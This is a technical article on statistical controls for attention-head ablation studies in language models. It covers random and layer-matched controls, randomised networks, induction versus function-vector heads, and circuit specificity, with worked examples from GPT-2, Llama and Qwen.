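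They then ran a sufficiency test by zeroing the other ten heads and measuring the AUC (called AUROC above), which is the probability that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of another kind. The full model reached 0.979 and the six heads alone 0.953. They repeated the test with 200 random sets of six heads. Because this test keeps the heads instead of removing them, b counts the random sets that performed at least as well as the chosen one. Eight did, so p = 9/201 = 0.045.

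The chosen heads are therefore better than most sets of six, but if 4% of the model's 8,008 possible sets do as well, that is about 320 sets. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge this, and argue that their six heads stand out because they also form a readable chain, from a source in the first layer through the second layer to a final head in the last layer.

The random sets had a mean AUC of 0.869 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The standard error of the mean is 0.125/√200 = 0.009, which gives a 95% interval of 0.852 to 0.886. The chosen heads lie more than nine standard errors above the mean. A chart with this interval as the error bar, a common way to present such a result, would make the chosen heads look extraordinary and hide their overlap with the random sets.

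That interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average result across all random sets. It shrinks as they draw more sets, but the share of sets that match the chosen heads stays about the same. To find out whether the chosen heads are unusual, researchers need the spread of the individual results. Results from single random sets also varied widely in Kadir and Sonntag's steering test.

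The standard deviation can mislead in the opposite direction. An AUC of 0.953 is only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the results followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of random sets would score higher. Only 4% did, because some sets did very badly and stretched the distribution downwards. Rai and Ganguly rightly relied on the ranking instead. A histogram of all the random results, with a line marking the target, shows both the spread and the ranking.

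The control matched the number of heads but not their layers. Four of the 16 heads, three of them in the third layer, had no significant effect when removed individually. The chosen set contains none of these four, while nearly nine in ten random sets contain at least one. The chosen set has two heads from the first layer, three from the second, none from the third and one from the last, and only 6 × 4 × 1 × 4 = 96 sets fit that pattern. Testing all 96 would take fewer runs than the 200 random draws and give the chosen set's exact rank among them, although the lowest possible p-value would be 1/96, or about 0.01.

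One head in the first layer reaches 88.6% of the full model's AUC on its own, or about 0.868, which is almost exactly the average for six random heads. Three in eight random sets contain this head, which probably explains part of the spread in their scores. To test whether the other five chosen heads add more than random ones would, researchers could keep this head in every set and draw the other five at random.

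### One draw can dominate the average

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed whole layers instead of heads, but their results show a problem that affects any random control. They tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with 24 layers, of which six use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, which takes less computation on long texts. They removed a layer by passing its input on unchanged, which also removed the layer's MLP.

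The intact model had a perplexity of 7.6 on Wikipedia text. Removing the six attention layers raised it to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 over five draws, 66 times the figure for the attention layers. On that comparison, removing the attention layers seems to do much less damage than removing random ones.

But one of the five random sets contained layer 0, the model's first layer, and ablating that set gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, below the 625 for the attention layers. The average over all five, about 41,000, therefore suggests that the attention layers matter less than random ones, while most of the individual sets suggest that they matter more. The experiment does not establish either conclusion, because at least one of the five random sets did more harm than the target set, so p cannot be lower than 2/6 = 0.33.

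The result also depended on whether any of the random draws happened to include layer 0. Each draw of six layers out of 24 had a 25% chance of including it, so there was a 24% chance that all five draws would miss it. In that case Borobia and colleagues would probably have reported an average near 350 and concluded that the attention layers matter more than random layers. They point out the effect of layer 0 and advise caution, but still describe the ratio of 66 as a measure of redundancy.

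Reporting the median would have reduced the influence of the extreme draw. Averaging the logarithm of perplexity would have helped less. The four ordinary draws average at most ln 350 = 5.86 and the extreme one is ln 204,370 = 12.23, so the overall average is at most 7.13. That is a perplexity of at most about 1,250, or about twice the figure for the attention layers instead of 66 times. But neither summary fixes the underlying mismatch, since layer 0 uses linear attention and could never be part of the target set. A control matched by depth would pair each attention layer with a neighboring linear layer.

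The comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer, relies on the same averages. Borobia and colleagues found that removing six random layers multiplied perplexity by about 640,000 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 5,400 in the hybrid. They suggest that the hybrid tolerates damage better. Without the draw that contained layer 0, the hybrid's figure would have been about 46. Five draws are too few to compare two models when one draw can change the result by a factor of more than 100.

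The control had a different weakness on ordinary benchmarks, where both removals left the hybrid scoring close to what it could get by guessing. Removing the six attention layers lowered its average score on five tests from about 0.476 to 0.210, and removing six random layers lowered it to 0.206. With both scores so close to guessing, we can't tell which removal did more damage. Removing fewer layers would have left room for a difference.

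### Randomised networks

Random-head controls test the heads selected by a discovery method, but not the method itself. Any ranking has a top five, even if the scores are meaningless. To test the method, researchers can apply it to an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity did better than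 guessing. A correction for multiple tests should remove those weak correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to rule out.

For attention heads, the procedure has four steps:

1. Build a network with the same architecture and random weights.
2. Run the whole discovery method on it, with the same prompts, score and number of heads to select.
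3. Record the scores of the selected heads, and repeat with new random weights.
4. Compare these scores with those of the heads selected in the trained model.

Suppose the five heads with the strongest prefix matching in a trained model give an average weight of 0.6 to the right token. If the five best heads in random networks reach 0.05, the pattern comes from training. If they reach 0.5, most of it comes from the architecture, the prompts or the selection of the highest scores. The formula for p applies here too, with B as the number of random networks and b as the number whose selected heads score at least as high as the trained model's. The test requires no retraining, so it takes little compute even for a large model.

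A randomised network can check how heads were selected, but a random-head control is still needed to check the effect of removing them. The randomised network performs no better than guessing on the task, so removing its heads can barely lower its performance. Even a small effect in the trained model would look large by comparison.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls full randomisation a low bar and suggests stricter alternatives. Researchers can randomise a single block of the network to see whether a head's pattern depends on what that block learned. They can also run the method on a partly trained version of the model. If the method finds equally high-scoring heads in a version that can't yet do the task, a high score is poor evidence that a head helps with the task.

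## A complete test on GPT-2 small, step by step

Huang's study of GPT-2 small covers every step of the test, and anyone can repeat it. The full run took 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a GPU, and a second run reproduced every number. Huang wanted to know when removing a head supports a causal claim, so she used a simple task and chose the heads from the ablation results.

### The tasks and the heads

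In the copying task, each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three. After "river table music green. river table music", for example, the right answer is "green". Every word is a single token, and the words are random, so knowing which words usually go together hardly helps. Huang generated 200 prompts and split them into a discovery half, for choosing heads, and a held-out half, for testing them.

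The arithmetic task has 200 sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, such as "Q: 7+12=", where the right answer is "19". Huang used it only to check whether the heads she had chosen for copying matter less on a different task.

She zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn on the discovery prompts and chose the five whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so head 0.10 is head 10 in the first layer. The target heads are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0.

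### What each check changed

Huang ran both the faulty code, which intervened after the output projection, and a corrected version on the same discovery prompts. The two sets of 144 effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Two lists of five heads drawn at random would also have none in common about 84% of the time, so the faulty code did no better than chance at finding the important heads.

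The two versions differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. This is about a sixth of the effect of the target heads, though Huang calls the two comparable. It is also more than twice the average effect of a random head, which is enough to change how most heads rank.

The choice of measure also mattered. GPT-2 small copied the right word in 199 of 200 prompts (99.5%), but its average log-probability was −0.83, a typical probability of 0.44, so ablation could lower that probability without changing accuracy. On arithmetic, its accuracy was 0.0% and its average log-probability was −7.44, a typical probability of about 0.0006. If accuracy had been the measure, any heads whose ablation reduced copying accuracy would have looked perfectly specific to copying, because arithmetic accuracy could not fall below zero.

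She then measured the target heads on the held-out prompts and compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. Each layer-matched set had three heads from layer 0 and one each from layers 1 and 11, none of them target heads. The table shows the results next to those for DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2. Effects are in nats. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the target heads and the middle 90% of draws for the controls.

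| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 144 | 72 |
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on arithmetic | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correlation between faulty and corrected ablation | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Effect of target heads on copying | 0.412 (0.353 to 0.474) | 0.586 (0.511 to 0.661) |
| Effect of random heads on copying | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
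| Effect of layer-matched heads on copying | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Copying effect minus arithmetic effect, target heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying effect minus arithmetic effect, random heads | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 random sets had an effect as large as 0.412, so

p = (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001

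The layer-matched comparison gave the same value. It is the smallest p-value that 1,000 draws can produce.

The evidence that these heads serve copying in particular is much weaker. Zeroing a target head also lowered the log-probability of the right answer in arithmetic, by an average of 0.412 − 0.139 = 0.273 nats, about two thirds of its effect on copying. In 77 of the 1,000 random sets, the effect on copying exceeded the effect on arithmetic by at least as much as in the target set, so p = 78/1,001 = 0.078. The comparison also favours the target heads, because Huang had picked them for their large effect on copying.

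She repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task, having committed to reporting the result whatever it was. The target heads again had a larger effect on copying than both controls, with p = 0.001. But the difference between copying and arithmetic shrank to 0.056 nats, and its p-value rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that the heads' specificity to copying is not robust in GPT-2 small.

In DistilGPT2, however, the target heads passed this test as well (p = 0.001). Their effect on arithmetic was only 0.094 nats, about a sixth of their effect on copying. This result shows that the procedure can detect a large difference between tasks. It doesn't support the claim about GPT-2 small, whose heads are different. The two models also belong to the same family, so the replication is little evidence about other architectures.

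### What the random sets can and cannot show

The p-value of 0.001 is less impressive than it looks, because Huang chose the heads by the same quantity she then compared. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, and when a ranking is that stable, the top five will beat nearly every random set on almost any task. The comparison therefore shows that some heads reliably matter more than others for copying. The test would have been harder if she had chosen the heads by a different criterion, such as their attention patterns, as Crosbie and Shutova did in Llama-3-8B.

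Huang also averaged single-head effects for every set and never removed five heads at once, so the 0.412 nats is the average increase in loss from removing one target head. If the effects simply added up, removing all five would increase the loss by 2.06 nats and cut the typical probability of the right word from 0.44 to about 0.06. The actual effect could be much larger or smaller, since one head may duplicate part of what another does or depend on its output.

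At the speed of Huang's original run, 1,000 joint removals on the 100 held-out prompts would take about five minutes.

The arithmetic task is a poor comparison because GPT-2 small never gets a sum right, so it has no ability to add that an ablation could damage. The 0.273-nat loss may only mean that the model became slightly less likely to answer with a number, or that it spread probability differently across possible answers. A better comparison would be a task that the model does about as well as copying but that doesn't require repeating earlier words.

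### The published induction heads

Induction heads complete repeated sequences, so one might expect Huang's ranking to find them. Other researchers have located these heads in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found some while tracing how the model completes the John-and-Mary sentences, and checked them on repeated sequences of random tokens. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's output into simpler patterns. The table lists the heads each paper connects with repetition.

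| What the head does | Wang and colleagues | Kissane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; less clearly 5.8, 5.9 | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10; less clearly 7.2, 10.10 |
| Attends to the previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Attends to an earlier copy of the current token | 0.1, 3.0; less clearly 0.10 | 0.5, 3.0; less clearly 4.7 |

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists five induction heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. None of them is among Huang's five, but Huang's prompts should suit all of them. Head 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, and in Huang's prompts three words match. Kissane and colleagues found that this head's average attention to the token that should come next rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the match reached two tokens.

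Three of Huang's heads are in layer 0, so they can't be induction heads of the usual kind, which depend on a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues found most induction heads in the second-to-last layer of models with five or six layers, and before the halfway point in models with 24 or 40 layers. Layers 5 to 7 of GPT-2 small match this pattern, but layers 0, 1 and 11 do not.

Head 0.10 is the only one of Huang's heads in the table, and the connection is weak. Wang and colleagues saw it attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name, but in ordinary text it mostly attended to the current token. It also did not attend to the earlier occurrence when random tokens were repeated, a case closer to Huang's prompts.

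This mismatch means that the heads whose individual removal does the most damage need not be the ones that carry out the task. Huang's measurements could still be right, and she says explicitly that she is not claiming her heads compute induction. Several explanations are possible, and we can't tell from her data which is correct.

One explanation is that early heads support almost everything the model does. Kissane and colleagues found that heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly respond to single words and pairs of words, information that later layers would need for nearly any task. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports an extreme case in a toy transformer with four layers of four heads each. Once the model had learned its task, zeroing any head in the first layer raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, which the paper attributes to these heads' role in reading the input. The large effect of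 Huang's heads on arithmetic fits this explanation.

Zero ablation could also exaggerate the importance of early heads if they mostly add a constant. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), replacing the outputs of the first-layer heads with their averages raised a small model's squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these outputs depend little on the input, but zeroing such heads might still have done serious damage.

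The five induction heads may also compensate for one another when one is ablated. A ranking by single-head effects could then place all five low even if the model relies heavily on them as a group.

Finally, the fixed layout of the prompts may allow a shortcut. The answer is always the fourth word and four tokens before the last one, so a head could find it by position, without matching any words. There is no evidence that GPT-2 small does this, but Huang could rule it out by varying the number of words in the list.

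A first step towards resolving the mismatch is to check where the five induction heads rank on both tasks. This doesn't require running the model, because Huang published the effect of every head on each task.

### The strongest claim, and how to strengthen it

The data support the claim that in GPT-2 small, on short prompts that repeat a list of four common words, zeroing one of these five heads lowers the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.41 nats, far more than zeroing a typical head from the whole model or from the same layers. This claim concerns the effect of an intervention, the third of Huang's five levels. The data do not show whether the heads contain information about the words, whether they matter more for copying than for other tasks, or what happens when all five are zeroed together.

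Mean ablation would test whether the heads supply information about the prompt, but its result is hard to predict from work on other models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation on five heads that matter for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing all five heads' outputs with zeros lowered performance on GSM8K by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%, so most of the loss remained with mean ablation. Zeroing five random heads lowered performance by about 6%. But Park and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the forms of mean ablation practical for them to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

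Wang's study of GPT-2 small comes closest to the missing experiment. He gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Simultaneously replacing the outputs of the five induction heads with their averages removed 60.8% of this improvement. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while layer-matched random sets of 30 removed a median of 1.9%. He drew only five random sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, but the gap is very large. The result suggests that the published induction heads together matter a great deal for copying, though Wang's long random sequences differ from Huang's short lists of common words.

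To run the same kind of test on Huang's task, a researcher could keep her prompts, her split and her corrected code, and change the following:

1. Write a few hundred reference prompts with the same layout but seven different words, such as "river table music green. horse paper window". Average each head's output separately at each of the eight token positions. Averages from the copying prompts themselves would preserve any signal that a word has occurred before, because every one of those prompts contains a repetition.
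2. Replace the outputs of Huang's five heads with these averages, all five at once, and measure the log-probability of the right word on the held-out prompts.
3. Do the same with the five published induction heads. Since other researchers chose them on other data, their result would test a real prediction.
4. Remove 1,000 random sets of five in the same way, along with 1,000 layer-matched sets for each of the two target sets.
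5. Repeat the removals on a task that GPT-2 small can do without copying.

If ablating Huang's heads still did far more damage than ablating the random sets, the model would need the information about the prompt that passes through her heads. If the effect fell to the level of random heads, most of the original 0.412 nats probably came from removing constants. If ablating the published heads had a large effect and ablating Huang's had a small one, her ranking would have missed the heads that do the copying.

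## Heads that beat the random control but are not specific to the task

Most heads do little when researchers remove them, so almost any set of heads that does something useful will beat a random set, including heads that every task needs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing head 1.29 alone lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 78.5% to 1.2%. It also lowered the score on MBPP, a set of programming problems, from 58.4% to 0%, and the score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 68.0% to 23.2%, which is about what guessing would give. The head is therefore not specific to mathematics, though a test on mathematics alone might have suggested that it was. With the head zeroed, the model often repeated one sentence of its working on mathematics problems, and it answered every programming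 problem with the same function for finding prime numbers.

A set of heads can also beat the random control because it happens to include a few heads that carry out the task. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 heads carry out a task, and removing any one of them lowers the score by 12 points. A researcher picks ten heads for some other property, and two of them happen to be among the 20. If the losses add up, removing the ten lowers the score by 24 points. Ten random heads include an average of 0.2 of the 20, so removing them lowers the score by an average of 2.4 points. The chosen heads therefore beat the control by a wide margin, even though the property used to choose them has nothing to do with the task.

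### Induction heads and learning from examples

The second problem is hard to notice, as shown by research on few-shot learning, in which a model has to work out a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova tested whether models need induction heads for this. They scored each head of Llama-3-8B for prefix matching on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scored 0.98.

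They then mean-ablated the top 1% of heads (about ten) and the top 3% (about 31). They computed the averages over 500 samples of 3,000 tokens each, made by joining text from MNLI, a collection of English sentences from ten genres of speech and writing. This text can't reveal the answers to the test prompts, but it also lacks their layout of short examples and labels. The ablation therefore removes whatever a head contributes to every prompt in that format, as well as information about the particular examples.

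One of the tasks was the letter-repetition task described in the introduction, with the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". The table gives the accuracy with ten examples. Guessing would give 50%.

| Intervention | Top 1% of heads | Top 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Ablate the induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Block the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3% | 58.7% |
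| Ablate random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

The intact model scored 41.3 points above guessing. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads removed 77% of that margin, while ablating random heads removed 13%. With the top 3% ablated, the model scored close to guessing, so further damage could barely have lowered its score.

Each figure is an average over three selections of examples. The random-head figures average nine runs, with three random sets of heads each tested on three selections. Three sets are too few for a low p-value on any one task, but the results are more persuasive because they are consistent. Crosbie and Shutova tested 12 combinations of task and number of examples in Llama-3-8B and the same 12 in InternLM2-20B, a larger model. Ablating induction heads hurt performance more than ablating random heads in all 24 cases, at both set sizes.

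They also checked whether the heads were merely necessary for language in general. On ordinary tasks, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over no examples. On the subjectivity task, ablating the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of this improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy with examples more than accuracy without them on every task they analysed except hate-speech detection. Ablating random heads did not produce this pattern. This is good evidence that the induction heads are not merely necessary for language in general, although accuracy without examples starts lower and so has less room to fall. It doesn't rule out that the induction heads overlap with other heads that models use to learn from examples.

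Crosbie and Shutova ran the blocking experiment to show that the heads work by induction. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. In the repetition task, this did nearly as much damage as ablation, and in InternLM2-20B it did more. Ablating the top 3% of that model's heads lowered accuracy on the task from 88.1% to 72.5%, while blocking their pattern lowered it to 61.2%. Blocking may have done more damage because a blocked head moves its attention to other tokens and can supply misleading information, while an ablated head supplies only an average.

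Blocking the pattern also removes more than the ability to copy. Each prompt ends with a colon, and the tokens that followed earlier colons are the examples' labels. The block therefore hides every label from the chosen heads at the point where the model answers, which would disable any head that uses the labels to work out the task. Crosbie and Shutova report no comparison with blocking other tokens or with applying the same block to random heads. The experiment suggests that these heads collect important information from the examples, but not that they process it by induction.

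They acknowledge that removing one group of heads can't show whether other mechanisms also contribute. They still conclude that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning.

### Function-vector heads as a rival explanation

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, which might explain the same results. FV heads supply a function vector, which represents a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

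To find them, Yin and Steinhardt followed a method from earlier work:

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and average the head's output over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much the model's output for the right answer rises.

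In symbols,

FV score = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where p̃ is a shuffled prompt, a is the head's output, ā is its average over the correct prompts, and f(…)[y] is the model's output for the right answer y. A high score means that the head's average output contains enough information about the task to make up for some of what the shuffled examples lack.

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters for induction and for function vectors (FV), then compared the top 2% on each measure. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% in the others. But in most models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore probably remove many FV heads too, while a random 10% would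 contain only about a tenth of them.

They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, none of which was among the 26 used to choose the FV heads. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, as in Crosbie and Shutova's experiment, and ablating the top FV heads lowered it even more. The gap between induction and FV heads narrowed as the sets grew, as expected if the sets increasingly overlapped.

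They then repeated the test with the overlap excluded. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors, and when ablating FV heads, they skipped any in the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones, but removing the remaining FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

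The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, but the gap between their effects widened in larger models. A researcher who studied only small models could reasonably have concluded that both kinds matter.

The comparison somewhat favors FV heads. The FV score measures whether a head helps the model give the right answer in a few-shot prompt, which is close to what the ablation measures, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Choosing and testing the heads on different tasks prevents the selection from fitting particular tasks, but ablating FV heads is still likely to do more damage. This advantage can't explain why ablating induction heads did no more damage than ablating random ones once the overlap was removed.

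Excluding the overlap also means that heads scoring highly on both measures stay intact whichever kind Yin and Steinhardt remove. The test therefore would not detect any contribution these heads make to few-shot learning through induction. Removing only the shared heads would show how much they matter, but not which of their two functions is responsible.

The labels are less clear-cut when the heads are tracked through training. In the Pythia models, whose training snapshots are public, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell, while no induction heads started as FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the FV mechanism. They also consider that some heads may perform both functions, but point out that FV heads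 with low induction scores still matter a great deal.

### What remains of the first conclusion

In Llama-3-8B, removing the heads with the strongest prefix matching lowers few-shot accuracy far more than removing random heads from the same layers. This result still holds, but its explanation is now in doubt, because some of the ten or so heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may also have been FV heads. Their layer-matched control couldn't rule this out, since random heads from the same layers would rarely include FV heads.

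However, Yin and Steinhardt tested Llama 2 7B on natural-language tasks, while the original experiment tested Llama-3-8B on letter patterns, for which induction may be more useful. A direct test would score the heads of Llama-3-8B for function vectors, then remove the top 1% of induction heads that are not also FV heads. If accuracy on the repetition task stayed near the 85.9% measured after removing random heads, the overlap would explain most of the original effect. If it fell to around 60%, induction heads would matter for that task even without the overlap.

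### Circuits that serve every task

A rival set of heads can show that the chosen heads are not the best explanation for one task. Testing the chosen heads on several tasks shows whether their importance is specific to any of those tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with circuits of attention heads and MLPs.

They studied six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included two-digit addition, the John-and-Mary sentences and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components they kept for at least half of its prompts. They estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to approximate activation patching.

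They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a control, they zeroed an equally large random set of components from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

This averaged 0.56 for circuits found with EAP-IG and 0.11 for those found with RelP. Ablating the circuits therefore did more damage than ablating random sets, and a researcher who made only this comparison might have presented each circuit as the mechanism for its task.

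To test specificity, Li and Subramani removed every task's circuit in turn and measured the effect on each task. Let Δ(A, B) be the number of points by which accuracy on task A falls when the circuit for task B is gone. Then

specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

For example, suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits in turn lowers it by 58, 61, 55, 62 and 59 points. The average of those five drops is 59, so the gap is 1 point. All six circuits are about equally important for addition.

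This formula compares the effects of different circuits on the same task, which avoids a common problem. Comparing one circuit's effects on two tasks can mislead if one task is easier to damage, or if the model can't do one of them at all, as with arithmetic in Huang's test.

Removing a task's own circuit did barely more damage than removing another task's, with an average gap of 0.7 points for EAP-IG and 5.4 points for RelP. Two versions of Gemma 2 raised the RelP average, with gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1. Mean ablation gave similar averages of 1.6 and 6.9 points. The measure can detect specificity, since the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead of whole components.

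The gaps are most likely small because the circuits consist largely of MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition has about 57 components, including all 28 of the model's MLPs. Removing every MLP would ruin performance on almost any task. The circuits for the other tasks contain many of the same MLPs, so removing those circuits has similar effects.

This also weakens the random control. Li and Subramani say the random sets have the same mix of heads and MLPs as the circuits, but this addition circuit includes every MLP, so a random set drawn from the remaining components can contain only heads. EAP-IG's high necessity score may partly reflect the difference between removing MLPs and removing heads.

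Circuit size also affects the specificity gap. If the circuits are so large that removing any one of them reduces a model to guessing, the gap has to be close to zero, even if the circuits contain some specialised parts. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components for each prompt, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

Seventeen components of Llama-3.2-3B were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and only three of them were attention heads. Head 4.10 is an attention sink, which gave 76% of its attention at the last token to the start of the prompt. Head 15.18 is a better example of how a general head can look specialised. It gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the John-and-Mary sentences, so someone who studied only one of these tasks might call it a digit head or a name head. These figures are attention weights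 on 16 prompts per task, so they don't show how much any task depends on that head.

These results suggest that circuits that include whole MLPs may not be specific to the task. They are weaker evidence about small sets of attention heads, which could still be specific.

### Five heads that matter mainly for mathematics

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found small sets of this kind in six Llama and Qwen models. Instead of removing heads one at a time, the researchers removed many random subsets and worked out which heads were responsible for the losses. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they tested the model 100 times on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, with a different 2% of its heads zeroed each time. They then fitted the equation

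accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of the removed heads

using lasso, a form of regression that sets most of the effects to zero. The five heads with the most harmful effects became the target set.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when five heads chosen for a particular skill were zeroed. The last column is the average drop over four general tests of reading, everyday reasoning and factual knowledge.

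| Model | Skill | Fall on that skill | Fall on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rhyming | 27.7 | 3.6 |

The mathematics result in Llama-3.1-8B is impressive because removing the same heads lowered the score on one task by about 40 points and on the general tests by only 1. Removing five random heads also lowered the general test scores by about 1 point on average, so removing the mathematics heads did no more general damage than removing random ones. Li and Subramani studied Llama-3.2-3B, among other models, which suggests that the lack of specificity they found there comes more from the size and content of their circuits than from the model.

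A second test makes it less likely that the heads matter only for one dataset or style of answer. Ablating the heads chosen on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Two of the five heads, 16.21 and 15.13, accounted for most of the loss on GSM8K. Earlier researchers found that these two tend to attend to the first and second number in a sum, so they may supply the numbers for a calculation without doing any mathematical reasoning.

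The specificity comes partly from how the researchers selected the heads. The search sometimes returned heads like 1.29, which nearly every task needs, and they filtered these out before testing the rest. This is reasonable when the aim is to find specialised heads, but it means the result shows only that such heads exist, not that the heads most important for mathematics are usually specific to it.

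Averaging the general tests can also hide damage to one of them. Removing the rhyming heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the average by 3.6 points, but it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday description continues, by 9.9 points. The other three scores fell by 2.1 points or less. A report that claims specificity should therefore give the result for each test.

The choice of other tasks can change the name that researchers give to a head. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing head 0.14 lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 64.5% to 23.4%, while GSM8K fell by only 1.3 points. With just those two tests, it would look like a biology head. But MMLU fell by 36.7 points as well, and so did questions on chemistry and cybersecurity, by 20.3 and 15.1 points. The head seems to help with a certain type of multiple-choice question instead of any one subject. (It isn't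 necessary for all of them, since ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam, was unaffected.)

The full results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* show how each set of heads affects its own skill and the general tests, but not the other three skills, so they don't show whether the mathematics heads also matter for programming. Checking this would be a harder test of specificity than a comparison with reading questions, because programming often involves numbers and several steps of reasoning.

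### Choosing rival heads

The random control is still useful as a first test, but to support a claim about what heads do, researchers also need to compare them with other heads that could plausibly explain the same result. They should draw these comparison heads from a different hypothesis, as with FV heads, and choose them by a rule that does not depend on the final test. If the two sets overlap, researchers should separately remove the heads found only in the first set, those found only in the second, and those found in both, using a layer-matched control for each group.

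Sometimes the heads might be performing a simpler function than the one proposed. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help small Pythia models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In their sentences, the word that settled the meaning always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that attends to the previous token in any text would have looked like one that resolves ambiguity.

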